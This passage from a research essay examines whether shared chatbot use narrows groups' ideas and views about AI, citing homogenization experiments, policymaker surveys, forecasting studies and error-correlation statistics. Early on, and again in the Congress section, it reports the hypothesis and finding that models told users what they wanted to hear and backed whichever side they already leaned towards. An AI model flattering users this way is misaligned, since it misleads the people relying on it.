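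About 44% of those who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average views tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens hears from experts and discusses an issue at length. This is some evidence that people were responding to relevant considerations. The six models did not differ detectably in their influence.

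Yet views did not narrow. The standard deviation of ratings rose by 0.10 points on the chatbot questions and by a similar amount on the other questions. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant, so the conversations may not have widened the range of views either. In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation on the same chatbot questions had fallen by 0.13 points.

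This conflicts with the formula only if everyone gets the same answer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. Suppose a model's answer shifts by *c* points for every point the user's view differs from the average. The spread is then multiplied by 1 − w(1 − c) instead of 1 − w. With w = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the researchers' 23 points would fall to about 17. If c is 1, the spread does not change, and if c is higher, the spread grows. People may also have taken different lessons from similar conversations, which would add variety that the formula leaves out.

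A question about how chatbots should behave has no obvious number to anchor on, unlike a question about the probability of extinction. If chatbots give everyone who asks about extinction a figure near 10%, whatever the person believed before, c is close to 0 and the original formula applies. But no published experiment seems to have shown people a chatbot's estimate of that risk and measured how far their own estimates moved, so w is unknown for this question.

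## What shared AI help does to the range of a group's ideas

Most experiments on how AI affects a group's range of ideas have used stories and product ideas rather than opinions. Usually, each person's work gets better but becomes more like the other participants' work.

Many later studies build on the experiment in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. Some wrote alone, some could get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could get up to five.

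Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Stories by writers offered one idea were rated 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by people writing alone, and stories by writers offered five ideas were rated 8.1% higher. Ratings for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while high scorers gained very little.

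Doshi and Hauser also measured the cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between each story and the average of the other stories in its group. Stories by people writing alone averaged about 90.0, compared with 90.8 for writers offered one idea and 90.7 for those offered five.

These increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI. Later papers sometimes misleadingly describe those percentages as increases in similarity, which rose by only about 1%. That 1% figure understates the effect, because all short adventure stories score close together on this scale. Judging by the published standard errors, the increase was about half the standard deviation among unaided stories.

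Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use the AI, but if all of them do, readers get a narrower range of stories.

### How large the effect is

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If scores for how similar each work is to the rest of its group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would score higher than a randomly chosen unaided one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this a small effect and found that publication bias did not explain it.

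*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier meta-analysis, found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations. That figure apparently comes from only four studies, so the smaller estimate is probably more reliable.

The effect also depends on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. A policy aide who asks what the government should do about AI has a defined problem, so the effect on the aide's ideas may be larger than the average.

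The loss can be much larger when people simply take what a model gives them. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 ideas for student products from a 2021 MBA class with 200 from GPT-4. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. But its ideas were also more alike. Across five datasets, some from earlier research, AI-generated ideas were always more alike than human ones, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations.

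Those comparisons measure models against people rather than people with AI against people without it, so they are closer to a worst case in which everyone copies the AI. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones. Combining ideas from several companies' models, or varying the prompts, brought diversity almost up to the human level.

A company that can test ideas on customers might accept less variety in exchange for better products, but the aide can't test AI policies that way.

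How many people use AI also matters. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Suppose a share *x* of a group uses the same AI, and someone picks two of the group's works at random. The chance that both are AI-assisted is x², the chance that neither is assisted is (1 − x)², and the chance of one of each is 2x(1 − x). So:

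idea diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

H is the average difference between two unaided works, A between two AI-assisted works, and M between an unaided work and an assisted one. The table uses illustrative values of H = 0.6 and A = 0.4.

| Share using AI | Idea diversity if M = 0.6 | Idea diversity if M = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
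| 75% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When M is 0.6, a group in which half the people use AI loses only a quarter as much of its range as it would if everyone used it. When M is 0.7, the AI supplies ideas that people seldom have on their own, so the group's range widens with light use and then narrows as use becomes heavy.

In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments, the diversity of answers generally fell as AI use increased. One task was to suggest why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People's answers included an artist erasing an illusion and aliens draining the stars' energy, while all three AI answers printed in the paper involve dark matter. Diversity fell fastest when users copied the AI's answer. It also fell, but less, when they edited the AI's draft or had the AI finish their own.

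### Why the works become more alike

AI could make a group's ideas more alike by getting each person stuck on one line of thought, or by giving everyone similar suggestions. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, had 33 people think of ideas with ChatGPT and with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, but each person's own ideas were not, so similar suggestions are the more likely cause. All participants were told to look for ideas that nobody else would think of, so trying to be different did not prevent the effect.

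Anderson and colleagues also describe an experiment by Padmakumar and He on argumentative essays, which resemble views about AI more than stories do. People wrote with either the basic GPT-3 or a version trained to follow instructions, and only the instruction-trained version made their essays more alike. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers.

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) tested the explanation by changing the suggestions. In the original experiment, GPT-4 generated new ideas for each writer but always used the same prompt for a given setting. Wan and Kalman ran the prompt for a story on another planet 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91.0. They then had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the style of ten invented personas, including Carlos, a technophile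 from the Caribbean who loves comedy. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9.

New participants wrote stories either alone or with access to plots drawn at random from these 300, and Wan and Kalman analysed 97 of the stories. The table shows how much AI ideas changed the similarity of stories in each experiment, relative to writing alone.

| | Same prompt for everyone | Ten personas |
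|---|---|---|
| One idea available | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five ideas available | +0.72 | −0.36 |

The loss of diversity did not reappear with personas. Neither persona result differed significantly from zero, although an analysis of pairs of stories suggested that having one idea available made the stories less alike. The experiment was small, with only a 55% chance of detecting effects of the size it observed, so it is weak evidence that personas widen a group's range. It is better evidence that they prevent the original loss, because the published figures imply 95% confidence intervals that reach only about +0.4 for one idea and +0.6 for five, below the increases in similarity that Doshi and Hauser found.

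However, no one in the new experiment received ideas from the original prompt, so the comparison is between separate experiments with different writers and models. The new plots were also all set on other planets, and the unaided stories were slightly more alike than in the original experiment, which may have left less room for AI to make them more alike. Nobody rated the new stories, so it is unknown whether varied suggestions improve people's writing as much as the original ones did.

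Even so, similar suggestions now look like the main cause of the lost variety, especially as Nguyen and colleagues found that an AI with a more varied mix of models and personas reduced the loss. If this is right, AI help should narrow a group's ideas most on questions that chatbots answer alike, which probably include the chance of extinction. The effect should be weaker for contested policies if one chatbot argues for its own side and another supports whatever the user already thinks.

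### Asking, suggesting and rewriting

How people work with a model also affects the range of their ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026), 486 people each had to invent a new use for a part of a car, such as a camera or a speaker. Some worked alone and the others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways. Staff with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas. Diversity in the table is the average distance of an idea from the centre of its group's ideas.

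| | Idea quality | Idea diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 |
| Model rewrites the person's idea | 3.11 | 0.309 |
| Model makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 |

Rewriting again produced ideas that were better but more alike. People typed an idea of ten words or fewer, and the model developed it. In a sample of these conversations, 90% of people accepted the result without adding anything of substance.

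The questioning model improved quality without reducing diversity, though people found it harder to use. It also supplied facts about car technology and analogies from other fields to help people find alternatives, so the questions may not fully explain these results.

The ordinary chat, which is closest to how people use chatbots, made ideas neither better nor more alike. Maier and colleagues suggest that some of its users strayed from the task, which would make their ideas look more varied than they were.

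A second experiment, in which 640 people devised products for British students, confirmed only part of this. A group's ideas were again more varied when the model asked people questions about their ideas than when it developed each idea in a single step, as it does for an aide who types "AI risk briefing, two pages" and sends off the result. This time, though, ordinary chat led to more varied ideas than questions did, and suggestions, which had done poorly before, led to more varied ideas than single-step development. When the model developed an idea over several steps, the results were about as varied as with questions.

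### From stories to strategy

Wan and Kalman describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used AI on client problems. The consultants produced more and better solutions, but the solutions were less varied. This work is much closer to strategy than an adventure story is, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when people argue about their ideas for months.

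Most participants in these experiments were strangers doing a short task, with no reward for being different. Researchers who study AI get credit for saying something new, which should weaken the effect among them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), Jo and Raghavan paid some people for stories that differed from other people's and paid others only for quality. The first group's stories were more varied. That group copied less of the AI's text, though they didn't use the AI less. A policy aide has little to gain from an unusual proposal and may have something to lose, so the effect could be stronger in government than in research.

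Rivalry is a less dependable protection. Two laboratories may both want to avoid duplicating work, but to do that, each has to know what the other is planning. Even the rival firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model could end up using the same algorithm.

Debate could widen or narrow the range of a group's ideas. A colleague may point out that three people have made the same proposal, or raise an objection that the chatbot left out. But people who debate also persuade one another, as the narrowing of views in the deliberative polls on chatbots suggests. Debate would do little to restore the missing ideas if everyone had prepared with the same chatbot.

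Shared AI help should narrow a group's ideas less when its members know the subject well. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the more creative writers asked for AI ideas as often as the others did, but the quality of their stories hardly changed, perhaps because they already had good ideas of their own. People who have spent years on AI policy also bring their own documents and questions to a chatbot, so they should get more varied suggestions than the experiment's writers, who all pressed the same button to get ideas.

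De Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary evidence that people's ideas stay more alike on new tasks after they stop using AI. In one such experiment, which Wan and Kalman attribute to Kumar and colleagues, people who had received strategic coaching from an AI produced less varied ideas as a group after the coaching ended than people who had never had AI help. If this effect builds up over years of use, experiments with a single short session will understate it.

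The effect should also be stronger among people who study AI because they know one another's work. The writers in these experiments never saw one another's stories, so those with AI couldn't influence those without it. In a real field, someone who has never used a chatbot can still pick up its suggestions from a colleague's paper or a meeting. The difference between unaided works, H in Nguyen and colleagues' formula, would then fall as more people used AI, and the group would lose more diversity than the formula predicts.

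But a small field whose members read the same papers may start with a narrower range of ideas than a crowd of strangers. A chatbot could give such a group ideas from labour law or public health that none of its members would have raised. The right-hand column of the adoption table shows this case. Occasional use of AI widens the range, and the loss comes only when most people rely on it.

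## Who consults models about AI, and whether views have narrowed

If light use of AI widens a group's range of ideas and heavy use narrows it, the effect on views in AI policy and research depends largely on how many people in those fields already rely on chatbots. Most available figures cover AI use in general. They seldom separate people who ask a chatbot what to think from people who ask it to edit a memo, and none measure how often people ask about AI's future.

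### Policymakers

The most relevant survey is Penta Group's poll of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI about level with experts and web searches. The most common uses were background research on policies (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%), so policymakers seem about as likely to use AI to learn about an issue as to write about it.

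The 27% covers any topic, so the share who consult AI about AI policy could be much lower. "Informs" could also mean anything from looking up a date to adopting a recommendation. And people may not notice when a model influences them, as in the co-writing experiments.

Spending records give a better idea of which products offices buy, but not of how they use them. In the year to 31 March 2026, the House of Representatives spent $100,580 on ChatGPT and $13,160 on Claude, according to a CNBC count described in Gizmodo's *What Is Congress’s Favorite AI Tool?* Their shares of this combined spending, 88% and 12%, give an effective number of suppliers of about 1.4. The Next Web's *Congress hasn’t written AI’s rules yet* reports that ChatGPT appeared in the accounts of at least 71 members' offices, roughly one in six.

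The count leaves out free accounts, almost all of the Senate, and AI that comes inside larger software contracts. The last omission is a big one because the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff now use about half of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Spending is also a poor guide to use. Democratic offices spent more than three times as much as Republican ones on the tools CNBC could identify, but in the Penta survey Republicans were more likely to use AI every day (69% against 57%).

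Even if every office used ChatGPT, their views might not converge, because the GPT model that Pradhan and colleagues tested mostly supported whichever side the user already leaned towards.

The Inquirer's article, which draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, illustrates how they use AI for a mix of drafting and forming views. One press secretary uses Claude to find reporters' contact details but never to write in her boss's name. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions.

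The choice of witnesses may matter more than any polished speech, because committee members hear only from people who are invited. If several committees ask the same chatbot who should testify about AI, they may get the same few names.

### Researchers, forecasters and the public

The best large-scale evidence of scientists' model use comes from traces in their writing. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of each biomedical paper resembles AI-assisted writing. The average rose from 5% in 2021, when most of it was false alarms, to 19% in 2025. Computer scientists probably use models more heavily. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five disciplines and found that words that models use unusually often, such as "underscore",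 had spread most in computer science.

These traces measure drafting. Zheng and colleagues cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely than the rest to use it for other research tasks, such as searching for information and framing ideas. We can't infer from these ratios how many scientists use AI for either purpose, or how many AI researchers ask a model what to expect from AI.

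Forecasters now have a good reason to consult models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on standard questions. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with one of the companies that build AI forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that such a forecaster is usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Two rival forecasting services may therefore be running the same model.

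It is unclear how many human forecasters of AI progress use AI models in their work, but a few describe doing so. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes delegating much of the scoring of ten predictions about AI to two models. For *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt asked three AI assistants to grade a set of predictions, and ChatGPT and Claude both gave the first prediction 8 out of 10. This practice deserves some attention because forecasters find out where they went wrong by grading old predictions.

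Among the public, hundreds of millions of people use AI each week, according to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*. Probably only a small share of their conversations are about AI's future, just as basic income seldom came up in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used three studies to look for signs of models' influence on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into a community forecast.

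The first study measured error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. An error was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The three pairs had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

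Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The number is less impressive than it looks, because the outcome is part of every error. When an event that everyone considered unlikely happens, everyone is wrong in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. Take two forecasters whose probabilities are unrelated to each other and to what happens. Their error correlation is still:

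variance of outcomes ÷ (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

Two people guessing at random could have errors as correlated as the models' errors. If 30% of events happen, the variance of outcomes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and if each person's forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their variance is 0.0625. The correlation between the two people's errors is then 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.77. The human range that Spiro cites may not be a fair comparison, because it comes from earlier research and not from Metaculus users answering these questions. The models may well be very alike, but this figure doesn't establish it.

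The second study asked whether people had moved towards the models. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. Forecasts had shifted somewhat towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But people learn from events, and the models answered in 2025 with knowledge of much that had happened since, so both could simply have been closer to the truth. To separate these explanations, Spiro fitted this equation:

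shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' answer − old forecast)

The estimate of β₂, the models' separate influence, was 0.023, meaning that the community moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between the old forecast and the models' answer. A shift that small could easily be due to chance. But the study had only about 23% power, so it would have missed a real effect of that size roughly three times out of four.

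The 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, which leaves room for quite a lot of influence. β₂ works roughly like the whole community's weight on advice. If one forecaster in ten had consulted a model and moved 40% of the way towards its answer, about as far as players moved in Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the average forecast would have moved 4% of the way. (The community forecast is a median, which a minority of users may shift less.)

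A bigger problem is that the second reading came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when none of the three tested models existed. Forecasters could have consulted only an early ChatGPT, whose answers may have been quite different.

Spiro also found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts (p = 0.94), and describes this as no evidence of "variance collapse". This test compared forecasts across questions rather than different people's forecasts on the same question, so the result would have been the same even if every Metaculus user had adopted the community's forecast on every question.

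The third study compared the kinds of questions on which models and people erred. The table shows how many percentage points the average forecast was above the share of events that happened.

| | Models | People, before ChatGPT | People, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
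| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

If people had absorbed the models' biases, the last column should resemble the first. Instead, the models' pattern matched people's errors from before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87) but not their later ones (−0.28). Spiro's suggestion that the models inherited human biases from their training text is plausible, but the comparison covers only five categories, and the later technology figure comes from eight questions. Without technology, the first correlation falls to about 0.55. The change between the two periods could also be due to chance.

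These findings all concern models that forecast much worse than the Metaculus community. Claude, the best of the three, had a Brier score (an average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.161, compared with the community's 0.084. The newer results that Alexander and de Neufville describe concern accuracy, not error correlation, but they suggest that a repeat of Spiro's second study could come out differently. Forecasters were probably wise to ignore models in early 2023, but they may lose accuracy by ignoring them now.

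### Speeches and bills

Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of "extensions of remarks" (written tributes and commentary that members add to the record) as largely AI-written. The AI-written speeches were wordier, used "we" more than "I" and mentioned fewer specific bills.

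Decker then had Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was. In both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Substantive bills showed no such shift. Decker thinks the difference in the other texts probably reflects the models' writing style and members' choices about which texts to have AI write.

So chatbots have apparently not changed what members propose, which is unsurprising because members answer to voters and party leaders. The analysis is less informative about narrowing, because it compares average positions rather than their spread. If AI shifts both parties' speeches equally in the same direction, the gap between them does not change. The analysis is also a first attempt, published in a blog post. Decker has already withdrawn one result, about staff taking their AI habits from office to office, and Claude may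 not be a neutral judge of text it wrote.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that polishing by models cut the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50% but kept the core content, which is consistent with a change in style but not in substance.

College applications are more worrying. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. ChatGPT may not be the only cause, since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions probably changed what some applicants wrote about. Many 17-year-olds are still looking for something to say, whereas a politician's chatbot writes up a known position. The aide's question about AI policy could resemble either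 case, depending on whether the aide's boss has already taken a position.

### Scientific topics

A study of more than 400,000 scientific articles found that after ChatGPT's release, authors published more and their articles became more similar in content as well as style. A September 2026 *Nature* report on fears that AI is making culture and thought more alike covered the study, and 刘 (2026) summarizes the report in Chinese in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*.

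Bekkerman and colleagues' larger study gives some reason for doubt. They took random pairs from 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025 and measured how much the words and technical terms in each pair overlapped. Topic diversity was flat in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell almost in a straight line from 2015, as researchers moved into areas such as deep learning. That decline slowed slightly after 2021. Someone who looked only at computer science papers since 2022 could easily blame chatbots for a trend that began years earlier.

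Health and life sciences appeared to narrow faster after 2022, but most of that narrowing disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases that journals had been standardizing, such as those about licensing and authors' contributions. New formatting could also make ideas seem to converge in other studies that compare whole papers.

Zheng and colleagues instead found a broader range of work among 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical fields. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. Papers in the major fields also became more evenly spread across some 3,000 topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI ranged more widely than others, but they had also done so before ChatGPT, so AI use can't explain the whole difference.

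*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers and found that those using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the rest. Most of the AI in these papers was older software for analysing data, so the result has little to do with asking chatbots for advice. Hao and colleagues also found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful. Despite the paper's title, AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, too few to have narrowed science much by themselves.

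Grant proposals are more direct evidence of what people decide to work on. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated how much AI-written text each proposal's abstract contained and how much the abstract differed from everything the same agency had funded the year before. When they compared proposals by the same scientist, high AI use was associated with lower distinctiveness than low AI use, by about 5 percentile points among awards from the National Science Foundation and about 4 among those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

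AI's conventional wording doesn't seem to be the reason. When Qian and colleagues had a GPT model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' distinctiveness scores hardly changed. But scientists might use AI mainly for their more routine proposals, in which case AI would not be making the ideas more conventional. At the NIH, proposals with high AI use also had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher, which gives applicants who notice this a reason to use AI more.

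The narrowing could be greater if scientists let AI choose the topic. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the agents' starting papers than later human work did.

These results are compatible, because AI-assisted proposals can be more conventional than others while a field as a whole becomes more varied for unrelated reasons. But none of the studies measured opinions. Two papers that reach opposite conclusions about the danger of AI would share most of their technical terms, so Bekkerman and colleagues' method would rate them as very similar. If every researcher who studies AI risk came to the same numerical estimate of it, none of these measures would necessarily change.

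### Errors that people share without models

Even clear evidence that views had converged wouldn't show that chatbots caused the convergence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also made forecasts that were too low.

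The median forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly close. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. On Cybench, however, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

People could easily have made the mistake Todd describes without consulting a model. They had read the same published results and extended the same trends, and some may have been afraid of sounding gullible. A burst of unexpected progress also makes nearly everyone's forecast too low at once, just as an unlikely event does on Metaculus. Still, chatbots were widely available throughout the period, so Todd's scoring can't rule out that they contributed. A model whose training text ended a year earlier might well lead its users to expect too little progress.

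Published views did include a better answer. Company leaders' predictions were only slightly too optimistic, but many people had discounted them as hype, which was reasonable given the leaders' financial stake. A group can therefore share an error even when someone is publicly saying something closer to the truth.

Funding and fashion can narrow a field too. In *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden describe how generative AI increasingly dominates conferences, journals and funding calls in the social and behavioural sciences, and how many academics have rebranded themselves as AI researchers. That would reduce the range of subjects studied even if none of these academics asked a model what to study.

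### How to measure narrowing directly

The simplest first step would be to ask AI researchers the 2023 extinction question again, in the same words, along with how often they discuss AI's future with a chatbot. If the standard deviation of the extinction estimates had fallen well below 23 points, views would have converged. The survey couldn't show whether chatbots were the cause, because everyone has also seen three more years of AI progress. Comparing frequent chatbot users with other researchers wouldn't show this either, since the two groups may have differed all along, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' data.

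An experiment could isolate the cause. Researchers would first record people's estimates of the risk, what they see as its main cause, and the policies they would consider, in their own words. They would then assign people at random to four groups:

- one discusses these questions with a single chatbot
- one discusses them with chatbots from several companies
- one reads a set of articles by experts who disagree
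- one talks to a chatbot about something else

Everyone would answer the same questions again a week and six months later. The second group would show whether using several companies' models preserves any variety of views. The third would show whether people converge whenever they learn about the subject, with or without AI. Colleagues talk to one another, so it would be better to assign whole offices or laboratories than individuals, although that takes more participants.

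A change in the spread of views is harder to detect than a change in their average. Suppose a quarter of the people in the first group move 40% of the way towards a chatbot's answer of 10%, and the rest ignore it. If they start with the spread of views from the 2023 survey, the standard deviation falls by about 8%, from 23 points to 21. The experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, even if the answers followed a bell curve. In practice it would need more, because a few very high estimates can greatly change the standard deviation. Using each person's earlier answers would reduce the number somewhat.

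Only 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023, so an experiment on AI researchers alone could probably detect only large effects. Detecting smaller effects would require studying the general public, who may respond differently.

For policies, the experimenters could label each distinct proposal and calculate the effective number of proposals in each group. They should also list the proposals that became rarer, because people may have examined and rejected some of them, while others may have faded only because no chatbot mentioned them. They could also include a few questions that will have answers within a year, such as the best score on a particular test, to see whether the people who converged also became more accurate.

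## What a group loses when its errors are shared

If chatbots made people's views about AI more alike, a group could lose accuracy, because mistakes that everyone shares don't cancel out when the group pools its estimates. It could also miss a better strategy, because members who all favour one strategy may never try another.

### Why a crowd can beat its members

Suppose three people predict next year's top score on an AI test. They say 30, 50 and 70, and the score turns out to be 60. Their average, 50, is 10 points off. Two of the individual predictions are also 10 points off, and the third is 30 off.

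Write *x* for one person's estimate, *c* for the crowd's average and θ for the truth. Each person's error then has two parts:

x − θ = (x − c) + (c − θ)

Now square both sides and average over the group. The cross term, 2(x − c)(c − θ), averages to zero because people's deviations from their own average cancel. Rearranging what is left gives:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread

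Here the spread is the variance of the estimates. In the example, the average squared error is 367 and the variance is 267, so the squared error of the average estimate is 367 − 267 = 100. Scott Page calls this relationship the diversity prediction theorem. It holds for any set of estimates, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that they need not be independent.

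Under the theorem, a crowd can disagree more and still become less accurate. If the first person had said 0 instead of 30, the spread would have risen from 267 to 867, but the crowd's squared error would also have risen, from 100 to 400. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a case in which diversity slightly more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. The theorem guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of its members. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that a crowd can still do worse than most of its members.

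### How many independent judges a group is worth

A second formula shows how much a group gains from adding members whose errors are alike. Suppose there are *n* judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and every pair has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error combines *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) ÷ n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With *m* independent judges it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent judges:

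effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Spiro found an average correlation of ρ = 0.77 between three chatbots' forecasting errors. Three judges with that correlation are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.54 ≈ 1.2 independent ones, while three judges at ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.1. As the number of judges *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so it can never exceed 1.3 at ρ = 0.77 or 5 at ρ = 0.2.

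The figure of 1.2 makes the chatbots look more redundant than they are, because their forecasting errors on a question all include the same outcome. Studies of other tasks found lower correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model judges to check product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten judges pick the better of two answers.

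| | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Even in the best of these cases, ten models were equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. Using models from different companies helped little in Kohli's test, where the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.44 for two models from OpenAI or two from Meta. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, models from different families had less similar errors (0.34, against 0.53 within a family), and the panel beat every individual judge.

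Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same tasks would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That comparison favors people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most people shared would not have counted as one.

The effective number also leaves out any bias that all the judges share. If *B* is that bias, Page's fuller formula for the crowd's expected squared error comes to:

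B² + σ² ÷ effective number

Adding judges reduces only the errors they don't share. All three of Spiro's chatbots overestimated how often events would happen, so averaging their forecasts would leave much of that error in place.

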